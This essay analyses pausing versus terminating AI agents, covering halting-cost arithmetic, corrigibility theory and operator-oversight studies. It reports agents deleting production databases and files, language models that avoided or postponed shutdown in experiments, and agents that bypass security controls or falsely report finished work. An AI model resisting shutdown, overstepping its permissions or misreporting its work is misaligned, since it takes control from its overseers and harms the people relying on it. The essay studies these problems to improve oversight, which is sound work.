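The saga failed for four of the five reasons because its compensating action ran after the email had been sent. Replay failed after tool errors and timeouts because the retry sent the email again. In a matching set of trials where the email should have been sent, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking every email. The last row shows how much depends on the developer's labels, which is worrying given how often Sufi disagreed with the original ratings of tools.

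If an agent's actions wait in a queue before they take effect, an operator can stop the agent and cancel the ones still waiting. For example, the operator can cancel the email to the wrong customer at turn 95 if it is still in the queue, even though the agent "sent" it at turn 92. But the queue can't guarantee that a group of actions will either all happen or not happen at all. If two emails are waiting and the mail service fails after sending the first, the second remains unsent.

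The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes file changes in a private copy and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task against the firm's rules. This lets it catch problems that no single action reveals, such as an agent that reads a log containing a password and then posts a summary of the log to a chat channel. In 45 workflows built to contain such risks, it stopped every harmful effect before release, while checks modelled on existing defenses stopped 14. Once a message has left the outbox, though, the system can only record it or compensate for it.

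### What the waiting costs

Holding actions back causes delay. Atomix's checks added almost none in its tests, but waiting for a person takes much longer. Chen and colleagues report that tasks ran about 25% to 28% faster with Cordon than without it, but that comparison excludes time spent waiting for human approval, which is the delay a firm would notice most.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has a simple way of counting these costs. Adapted to a single held action, the cost of waiting for $T$ hours is

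$$wT + \kappa + \eta$$

where $w$ is the cost of each hour's delay, $\kappa$ is the cost of interrupting someone and $\eta$ is the value of the time they take to answer. A firm could compare this with $pD$, where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong and $D$ is the damage it would do.

In an invented example, an email has a 1% chance of going to the wrong customer, and that mistake would cost the firm $2,000, so $pD$ is $20. If each hour's delay costs $3 and the interruption and answer together cost $4, a two-hour wait costs $10 and is worthwhile, but a 60-hour wait over a weekend costs $184, far more than $pD$. Holding works best for actions whose results the agent doesn't need. If the agent can work on other records while the email waits, $w$ is close to zero and the firm can hold the email until Monday.

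Many firms can tolerate short waits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agents in commercial use, found that 66% were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. The number of questions a gate asks may be a bigger problem. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that a gate covering every action at R2 or above would have asked an average of about 1.6 questions per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a question. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) reduces the number of questions by asking only about actions that commit the user to something, and routine ones need only a single tap.

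### Where the backups were

If nobody has held an action back, recovery may depend on a backup that the agent couldn't reach. On February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a file listing what already exists, and Grigorev had left that file on an old computer. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, Grigorev says he noticed that Terraform was creating everything again and cancelled the command. This stopped Terraform, but it had already created some duplicates.

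The serious damage came during the cleanup, when Grigorev asked the agent to delete the duplicates and copied the old file across to help it identify them. The agent loaded that file, which described the live systems of a separate course platform, and then issued a Terraform command to destroy everything listed in it. Grigorev saw the agent's explanation for using the command, thought it sounded logical and let the command run. It deleted a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots.

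Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the loss and the recovery. The deletion turned out to be R3 on the Reversibility Classes scale, because recovery was possible only with outside help. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and restores one every day to check that it works.

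TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a case in which deleted files could not be restored from version history. According to a developer's since-deleted post, Claude Code removed 48,218 project files in 103 seconds. The version history was in the same project folder, and the agent's script had damaged it too.

In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database through the programming interface of its hosting company, Railway. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a storage volume deletes all its backups, and PocketOS at first fell back on a three-month-old copy, according to TechRepublic. Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. At the time, Railway's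 website held deletions for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Both now wait 48 hours, so a customer who notices a mistaken deletion the next day can still cancel it.

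## Does cheap pausing lower the stakes of halting?

Backups and delayed deletions limit the damage when an agent goes wrong, while easy pausing limits the disruption from stopping an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Operators can therefore step in at a lower level of suspicion. Simple arithmetic shows how much lower, though the demand on the operator's time soon outweighs the disruption from the pause. Easy pausing may also affect the agent's behavior, because a goal-directed agent that expects to resume has less to lose from a stop.

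### What a needless halt costs

Suppose the record-moving agent's operator sees something odd at turn 90, halts the agent for half an hour to read the log, and finds nothing wrong. A pause leaves no work to repeat, but if the operator terminated the agent, the firm loses four and a half hours of work, the $41 it had spent on the model, and the time it takes to clear the half-filled database.

Saving the agent's state takes seconds, and storing it costs little. By Cloudflare's figures, 10,000 agents that hibernate 99% of the time need computing power for only about 100 at once. Keeping a sandbox on costs more. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a rate of 12 cents per 20 minutes for a hosted container with 4 GB of memory. At that rate, half an hour would cost 18 cents and a 60-hour weekend would cost $21.60, though OpenAI's own containers expire long before that.

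A pause can also let the model provider's cache expire. The provider stores the model's calculations on the conversation so that the next request can reuse them at a large discount. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used the cache. An agent whose turns take three minutes therefore renews the cache as it works. OpenAI keeps the cache for its newer models for at least 30 minutes after each use. Both companies charge more for a longer lifetime.

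| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a million tokens from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Writing a million tokens, default lifetime | $10 (5 minutes) | $10 (30 minutes) |
| Writing a million tokens, longer lifetime | $16 (1 hour) | $20 (12 hours) |
| Resuming a 200,000-token conversation, cache alive | $0.04 | $0.08 |
| Resuming it after the cache expires, default lifetime | $2.00 | $2.00 |

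The last two rows, calculated from the listed prices, show a fifty-fold increase for Fable, but only from four cents to two dollars. A ten-minute tool call would also outlast the five-minute cache, so some runs incur this cost several times without anyone pausing the agent. Changing the agent's tool definitions during a pause also forces the provider to process the whole conversation again, however short the pause.

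The harm from delay is harder to estimate because it can increase suddenly. Suppose the job has to finish by six in the evening and has an hour to spare. One half-hour pause uses half of the spare time, a second uses the rest, and a third makes the job late. Terminating the agent at turn 90 makes it at least three and a half hours late.

Pausing an agent can be more disruptive than terminating it if the agent holds database locks. While the agent changes a group of records, the database may lock them so nobody else can edit them. If the operator freezes the agent's process at that moment, support staff may have to wait until it resumes to edit those records. Killing the process usually closes its connection, and the database then cancels the unfinished change and releases the lock. Pausing between turns avoids most of this disruption, as long as the agent doesn't hold locks from one turn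 to the next.

Finally, somebody has to read the log. The table adds up these costs for the half-hour check. The cache price is real, but the other figures are invented, including the $16 an hour that delay costs the firm and the $100 an hour for staff time.

| Cost of a needless halt at turn 90 | Pause | Termination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model use | $2 | $41 |
| Delay (half an hour or five hours) | $8 | $80 |
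| Clearing the half-filled database | $0 | $279 |
| Cost before review | $10 | $400 |
| Half an hour of review | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $60 | $450 |

### How suspicious should the operator be?

Let $p$ be the chance that the run is going wrong, $C$ the cost of a needless halt and $H$ the harm that a timely halt averts. Halting wastes $C$ if the run was fine, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of $pH$. The operator should halt when

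$$(1-p)C < pH, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose an agent may be overwriting good records with bad ones, and stopping it now would avert $5,000 of harm if it is. If halting an agent that was working correctly wastes $400 of work, the operator should halt it once the chance of corruption passes 7.4%. If a pause costs only $10, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

That comparison overstates the advantage of pausing because it leaves out the $50 cost of review. Including it raises the threshold to 1.2% for a pause and 8.3% for termination, since someone would also have to review a terminated run before restarting it. Pausing then lowers the threshold about sevenfold, not 37-fold. That is still a big difference. An operator would need a fairly specific reason for concern to reach 8.3%, but an unexplained command might be enough to reach 1.2%.

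The rule assumes that the operator must halt now or never, although a real operator can watch for another turn and learn more. It also assumes that the operator can estimate $p$, and few people can tell a 0.2% risk from a 1.2% risk by reading a log. Finally, it assumes that the review finds every problem. If the review finds only half of them, a halt averts $2,500 on average and the threshold for a reviewed pause roughly doubles, to 2.3%. The rule counts $C$ only when the halt was needless, but this makes little difference. If the firm pays $C$ either way, the threshold becomes $C/H$, which is still 1.2% for the reviewed pause.

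### Attention becomes the main cost

Review accounts for $50 of the $60 that a needless pause costs, so making the pause itself free would only lower the threshold from 1.2% to 1.0%. Cutting the review to 15 minutes would lower it to 0.6%, because the review would cost $25 and the cost of the delay would fall to $4. Once pausing works, a firm would therefore gain more from a clear summary of what the agent has done than from faster snapshots.

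An operator who pauses the agent right at the 1.2% threshold will find a real problem about once in 84 pauses. The 83 false alarms cost about $5,000 in total, which is what catching the one real problem saves, so the operator spends 42 hours reading logs and only breaks even.

A reviewer also has time for only 16 half-hour reviews in an eight-hour day. If 40 runs pass the threshold in a day, the operator has to choose the 16 most suspicious, and the formula no longer sets the real threshold. Pausing the other 24 doesn't solve the problem, because each one costs $16 an hour while it waits for review.

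### When the advantage shrinks

A pause is cheap only if the agent can resume. In the crash tests by Tianyuan Wu and colleagues, a live model finished 28% of tasks when only the conversation was restored. If the firm's pauses failed that often, 72% of them would also waste the $400. A needless pause would then cost $348 on average, including review, and the threshold would rise to 6.5%, nearly as high as for termination. Poor checkpointing would therefore cancel most of the benefit.

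Stopping can also do harm of its own. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, starts from the emergency button on an escalator, which anyone may press but which can injure riders if someone presses it without cause. A process plant needs a shutdown in the right sequence, and stopping one train affects others on the line. The record-moving agent has dangerous moments too. Suppose that at turn 110 it has locked customers out of their accounts to switch them to the new system, and that any halt in the middle of this does $1,000 of damage. If $D$ is that damage, the operator should halt when

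$$p > \frac{C+D}{C+H}$$

This gives 20.9% for a pause and 26.6% for termination, both with review. Pausing is still better, but by a much smaller factor than before. The firm could reduce $D$ by having the harness reopen the accounts before it stops.

The law offers little guidance on this. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, it doesn't settle what counts as safe. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again, the two things that separate a pause from a termination.

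A halt is also worth less after some of the harm has occurred, since $H$ covers only harm the operator can still prevent. If $4,900 of the $5,000 in harm has already occurred, $H$ is $100, and even a reviewed pause makes sense only when the chance of trouble exceeds 37.5%. Cheap pausing is therefore most useful early in a bad run, when the operator has little evidence but can still prevent most of the harm.

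### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

An ordinary pause doesn't need the agent's cooperation, because the harness can withhold the next model call. The agent's incentives matter if the agent can get around the harness, for example by leaving a program running in the background or by misleading the operator about what it is doing.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why a capable agent might do this. The paper considers agents that maximize a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. For almost any such function, the agent can expect a higher score if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody programmed it to value survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal would probably do worse by the current score.

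An obvious remedy is to give the agent a reward for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly right. If it is too low, the agent still has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. A method called utility indifference sets the reward so that the agent expects the same score either way. If $U_N$ is the agent's normal score and $U_S$ its score for shutting down properly, the method adds a correction

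$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

Soares and colleagues show that this correction also fails in other ways. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not give up any of its score to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the correction makes up for whatever the agent loses when someone presses the button. The agent can also gain by pressing the button after bad luck. For example, suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only outcome without a shutdown is heads, so the correction raises its expected score to 10. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that if the designers wait to calculate the reward until the agent reaches a point where someone could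 press the button, the agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point.

### What changes if the agent can resume

These arguments treat shutdown as the end of the agent's work. Suppose instead that a task is worth 100 to the agent, that a pause lasts two hours, that the task loses 1% of its remaining value each hour, and that the agent has a 95% chance of resuming. The value left is

$$100 \times 0.95 \times 0.99^2 \approx 93.1$$

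The agent loses 6.9 from the pause, whereas it would lose 100 from termination. About 5 of the 6.9 comes from the risk of never resuming and 1.9 from the delay. The agent's expectations about resuming therefore matter more than the length of a short pause. If the agent correctly expected operators to resume only half of the agents they paused, it would lose 51 from the same pause.

A loss of 6.9 gives the agent a reason to resist a pause only if it would lose less by resisting. If disabling the pause mechanism would lose it 10 in wasted effort and trust, the agent would disable the mechanism to escape termination but not to escape a pause. If it would lose nothing by disabling the mechanism, avoiding the 6.9 loss would be reason enough. Ten pauses would leave the task worth about 49, so an operator who pauses more often because each pause does little harm loses some of the advantage of pausing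 over termination.

A smaller loss should also make errors in utility indifference matter less. If the designers get the correction wrong by 10%, the agent has an incentive of about 10 to avoid termination but only 0.7 to avoid the pause. A smaller loss wouldn't fix the problems with the machinery or the coin.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, show that even temporary stops can teach an agent to avoid them. Their example is a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to about 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody meant to discourage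 it from carrying boxes.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns, so that it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning already does this under some conditions, because it judges an action by the best thing the agent could do next, rather than by what an operator forces the agent to do. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does learn from the forced actions, but a small change fixes this. These results apply to particular learning algorithms and don't show that a language model trained differently would have the same property.

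Orseau and Armstrong leave planned pauses as an open problem. Their example is an agent that stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally, it would prepare for the stop rather than resist or ignore it, as the record-moving agent might by finishing a batch of records first. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare, so they suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

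### Pausing makes human mistakes cheaper

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. A person who always decides correctly will stop only harmful actions, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch working.

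Suppose a robot can act at once or wait for a person's approval, and its action has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −300. Acting at once is worth 60 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 90, because the harmful action is blocked and a blocked action is worth 0. If the person also blocks 40% of good actions, waiting is worth only 54, and the robot would do better to bypass the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that a robot has less incentive to accept oversight as the person makes more mistakes or the robot becomes more certain.

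Their model doesn't include pauses, but adding one to this example changes the answer. If a mistaken stop is only a pause, a good action is still worth 93.1 after it. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times (0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 93.1) \approx 87.5$$

This is well above 60. Waiting would be the better choice even if the operator paused every good action. Resumable stops therefore make imperfect oversight much easier to accept for an agent that is unsure of its goal. An agent that is certain it is right doesn't get this benefit, because it expects to learn nothing from the operator's decision and still loses 6.9 with every pause.

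### If the goal may change during the pause

Being resumed later is worth much less to an agent if its goal may be changed during the pause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers will give the agent a new goal, and that work toward the new goal has no value under the old one. The value of the pause to the agent then falls from 93.1 to about 47. If the new goal would lead the agent to undo its earlier work, a pause could be worse than termination by the old goal's standard. This is the second incentive that Soares and colleagues describe, and saving the agent's state perfectly does not remove it.

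Operators often pause an agent to change what it does. If the operator tells the record-moving agent to leave out closed accounts, that is useful information to an agent trying to do what the firm wants, but an agent fixed on moving every record has a reason to resist it. Promising never to change an agent's goal during a pause would remove that reason, but also much of the point of pausing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about real systems from such arguments. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to, because it also has a preference about what to do once its owner has spoken. Thorstad's main target is the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe,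 but the point applies to pauses as well. The calculations above show how an incentive would change if an agent had it, but only experiments can show whether today's agents behave as if they have it.

### What shutdown experiments have tested

Thorstad summarizes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

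Thorstad also describes follow-up work at Google DeepMind in which three leading models completely stopped resisting shutdown when told exactly how to let it happen. They also stopped when told that the developers would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That message should have increased resistance if the models were resisting out of fear of a permanent end, but it also gave them a reason for the shutdown, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of permanence.

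*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. The researchers inserted a stop request at various points in recordings of agents and developers at work, then observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. The study ran 63,000 trials across seven models, six requests and 150 recorded tasks or sessions.

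The models usually stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench's bug fixes, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. In separate runs without the signature check, the rates were often much higher. Claude Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench, for example, rose from 0% to 23%.

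Some of the stated reasons for non-compliance suggest that a credible promise to resume might help. On SWE-bench, 14% of non-compliant responses cited a nearly finished task, and another 12% prioritized the task. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". A checkpoint would have preserved that fix. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the reason given for the request was that the requesting team had cancelled the task, so there was no longer any point in finishing it.

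Other reasons are unrelated to losing work. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, and on SWE-bench about half gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

None of the six requests promised that the agent would resume. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares a promised pause with a permanent shutdown, using the same agents and tasks. The usual scoring could also hide a difference, because an agent that asked for ten seconds to save its work could score the same as one that refused to stop. Biyani and colleagues count postponing as non-compliance, and the grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) treat attempts to delay, avoid or reverse a shutdown as resistance.

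Biyani and colleagues have released their code, so the missing comparison should be fairly easy to run. Researchers could insert three versions of the same signed request: one with only the instruction to stop, one adding that the harness has saved the work and will resume it tomorrow, and one adding that the run is over for good. If concern about unfinished work drives non-compliance, the promise to resume should reduce it most late in SWE-bench runs, where the overall non-compliance rate rises from 0.3% to 1.2% and models more often write that they are nearly done. The promise should make little difference on Terminal-Bench, where the most common objection is that the request looks fake.

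## Do operators step in more often when pausing is cheap?

The last section's halting rule implies that operators who can pause an agent should step in earlier and more often than those who can only terminate it, if the losses from a halt are what hold them back. No published experiment seems to have compared the two groups, but indirect evidence suggests that other things hold operators back at least as much.

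### What a test would need

A good experiment would vary only how much work a pause loses. Researchers could record 40 runs of the record-moving agent, plant an error in a few of them, and replay them to operators who can stop the agent at any point. For half the operators, the stop button pauses the agent, which later continues from the same turn. For the other half, the same button on the same screen sends the agent back to turn 1. All operators' pay would depend on the work finished and the harm avoided, so that losing a run lowers their pay.

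The replay matters because live agents make different mistakes each time, and those differences might explain a gap between the groups. The errors should also be rare, since people who find a mistake in every second run will watch far more closely than operators normally do at work.

A test of this question should measure more than the number of interventions, because an operator who pauses constantly will catch every error but get nothing done. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has a suitable scoring rule, although its supervisor is an AI. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action. It loses credit for disrupting an agent that was going to succeed and for letting one make a mistake. A study of people would also need to measure the harm done before each stop. It should have a second stage in which operators choose how many agents to run and what to let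 them do, since making pausing easier might change those choices too.

### The nearest experiment

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. In the study, 37 people supervised an agent doing office work, such as scheduling events and updating customer-support records, through two interfaces. One was a chat window beside a video of the agent's screen. The other, TaskVM, had controls for checkpoints and rollback, and showed what the agent was supposed to change, what it had to leave alone and what the applications currently contained. The agent was a recording, so it made the same errors at the same moments in both interfaces.

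Eleven people rolled the agent back a total of 17 times with TaskVM, compared with two people and four rollbacks with the chat window. Some tasks included a scripted request to undo something, but 13 of the 17 TaskVM rollbacks happened in other tasks. People also felt more able to stop and redirect the agent with TaskVM, rating this 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for chat.

So people use an easy way to go back when they have one, but it may not make them better supervisors. In each condition, 12 of 35 scored interventions were right when first checked, and 18 of 35 were right by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat these equal rates as a check that neither interface offered easier opportunities to intervene. However, nobody succeeded with both interfaces, although with success rates near one half, chance alone should have produced about nine people who did. The way the tasks were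 divided between the interfaces may explain this, and it makes the equal rates hard to interpret.

The study can't answer this question. It changed the whole interface, so the extra rollbacks may come from the clearer display. Its script also required every participant to pause in every task, so the number of pauses doesn't measure how willing they were to pause.

### What Claude Code's users do

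The largest set of data on real interruptions is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, so it can contain many model calls.)

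Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and it would mean that people who turn off approvals may still be supervising. But it doesn't show whether operators step in more often when pausing is easier. Pausing was presumably as easy for new users as for experienced ones, so something else must explain the difference between them.

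There are many possible explanations. Experienced users are better at recognizing mistakes, and they may trust the agent with more. They may also choose harder tasks, which Anthropic notes would naturally need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

The loss of approval prompts could explain the whole rise by itself. For example, a user might object to something in 9 of every 100 turns. With prompts on, the user refuses permission in four of those turns and interrupts in the other five. After switching to automatic approval, the user has to interrupt in all nine. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, although the user is no more willing to step in than before.

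Most of these interruptions were not attempts to prevent harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help to carry on alone. Interruptions can also rise or fall as the agent gets worse or better. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

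People also differ a lot when they have the same controls. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause, override and resume. Some hardly ever stepped in, and others made brief corrections early on and handed control back. A third group tended to step in late and finish the job themselves, and a fourth kept trading control with the agent. Some participants stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't recover from, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat. That fits the halting rule, since they were reacting to the harm a stop would prevent, but pausing was equally easy for everyone.

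### When saying no is already free

A permission prompt is about the easiest point to halt an agent. The harness has already stopped the agent, no work is lost, and the operator only has to refuse. If effort and lost work were the main obstacles to stopping an agent, people should be good at refusing dangerous commands at these prompts.

Operators may not step in even when an agent has already paused for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

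Anthropic published these figures to argue for its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake, and those who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw few. Even so, it is hard to see how making a stop less disruptive could help someone who approves a dangerous command when refusing it would disrupt nothing.

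In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so a high rate isn't a mistake in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and refusing a plan is about as easy as refusing a command. Plans are written for people to read and arrive before the work starts. The contrast suggests that operators would step in more if they got fewer requests and could understand them, though people may also have more opinions about plans.

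Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever that script contains.

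The same drift may affect people who review agents' finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers approved 27.9% of agents' submissions at the lowest level of experience and 42.4% at the highest, while their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have merited the extra approvals, and the experienced reviewers took longer to respond, so these figures are weaker evidence of fatigue than the planted commands.

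In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may just be tired. They also want permission requests to make clear whether an action can be reversed. Both recommendations draw on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

### Somebody has to notice

A pause button doesn't help an operator who isn't watching the agent. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied what people do while an agent works for a minute or so. Sixteen employees of a technology company made short videos or simple web applications with an agent. They left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits with the ordinary interface, but during only 7 of 63 with a side assistant that pointed out the agent's decisions and answered questions about them.

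Six participants said the assistant helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One, who was building a game, saw what kind of game the agent was making and stepped in. Without the assistant, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. The assistant didn't make pausing easier, but it let participants see more of the agent's work. Following that work took effort, and the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

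The study also offers a little direct support for the hypothesis. One participant had ideas for the project while the agent was working but didn't send them because that would interrupt it. A pause that lost nothing might have removed that worry. But this was only one person, and the ideas weren't warnings about harm.

Watching an agent live is only part of supervising it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards. Easier pausing mostly helps with live monitoring. Reviewing the work afterwards can't fully replace live monitoring, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

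People can also stop supervising without realizing it. In a first study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe their lapses in oversight afterwards but might not notice them as they happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects such lapses to the "irony of automation", in which better systems leave people less prepared for the rare cases where they are needed.

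More serious failures may be harder to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure in delegated work, such as agents that bypass security controls or report work they never did. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples. Users generally expected the kinds they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and people may judge a failure to be serious partly because it's hidden. But if the users are right, making pausing easier helps least with the most serious failures, because operators are less likely to notice them.

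### Assembly lines, cockpits and software releases

Other industries have deliberately made stopping less disruptive or free of blame. A Toyota assembly worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the worker's section, and stops there only if the leader hasn't cleared the problem. Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reports that a worker typically pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

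That is good evidence that people will often raise an alarm when a false one causes little disruption and their managers expect them to. But the plant had no comparison group for whom pulling the cord was more disruptive, so we can't separate the effect of low disruption from the effects of training and culture. The worker also has the defect in front of them, in a job they do by hand, while an operator is watching someone else's work, usually through a log, and may have no team leader to call.

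Aborted landings are a less encouraging comparison. Airlines explicitly tell their highly trained pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, and many promise not to blame them for it. Yet pilots abort only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Blajev and Curtis's 2017 report on these decisions for the Flight Safety Foundation.

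This case is closer to an operator's position, because the pilot has to interrupt a landing that will probably turn out fine. But unlike a lossless pause, aborting a landing uses fuel, delays passengers and carries its own risks. The 3% figure therefore shows that removing blame isn't enough, but not what pilots would do if they could pause the landing for ten minutes to think, without these drawbacks.

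The closest example of easy reversal comes from software firms, many of which now release small changes continually and reverse them if something breaks. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) found that this practice didn't reduce productivity or quality, even as the engineering team grew 20-fold. Firms that can easily reverse changes can evidently make many of them without more breakage. But these firms also test changes and keep them small, and nobody compared them with similar firms that lacked rollback. A bad release also usually shows up quickly in error rates, whereas a wrong address in a customer database may go unnoticed for months.

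### How more pauses can mean more harm

The software example also shows that people do more when their actions are easy to reverse. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when a safety measure makes them seem less dangerous. An operator with a good pause button might run more agents, watch each one less and give them wider permissions.

Some results suggest that they do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students delegated five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, which included checking which version of an assignment to submit. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10.

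The students most wanted control over the email, the only action that reached another person and couldn't be undone. If that was because they couldn't undo it, they would want less control over actions they could undo. However, the study measured ratings rather than interventions, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways.

A more direct hint comes from the TaskVM experiment, where average trust in the agent was 5.5 out of 7 with the recovery controls and 4.4 without them, although the agent made exactly the same mistakes. If people carry that trust into their next task, they may check less. In Mittal and colleagues' study, one user described discarding everything an agent had done and redoing the fix by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. That may be sensible when one command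 discards the work, but it would be less sensible for an agent that also sends email, which can't be undone that way.

Writing rules in advance may have a similar effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules for an agent beforehand with people who approved each action. When prompted about an action that went too far, the rule-writers approved it 66.8% of the time and the others 40.3%. Writing rules may have made people less careful, but the experiment can't show this because the rules also determined which actions led to a prompt.

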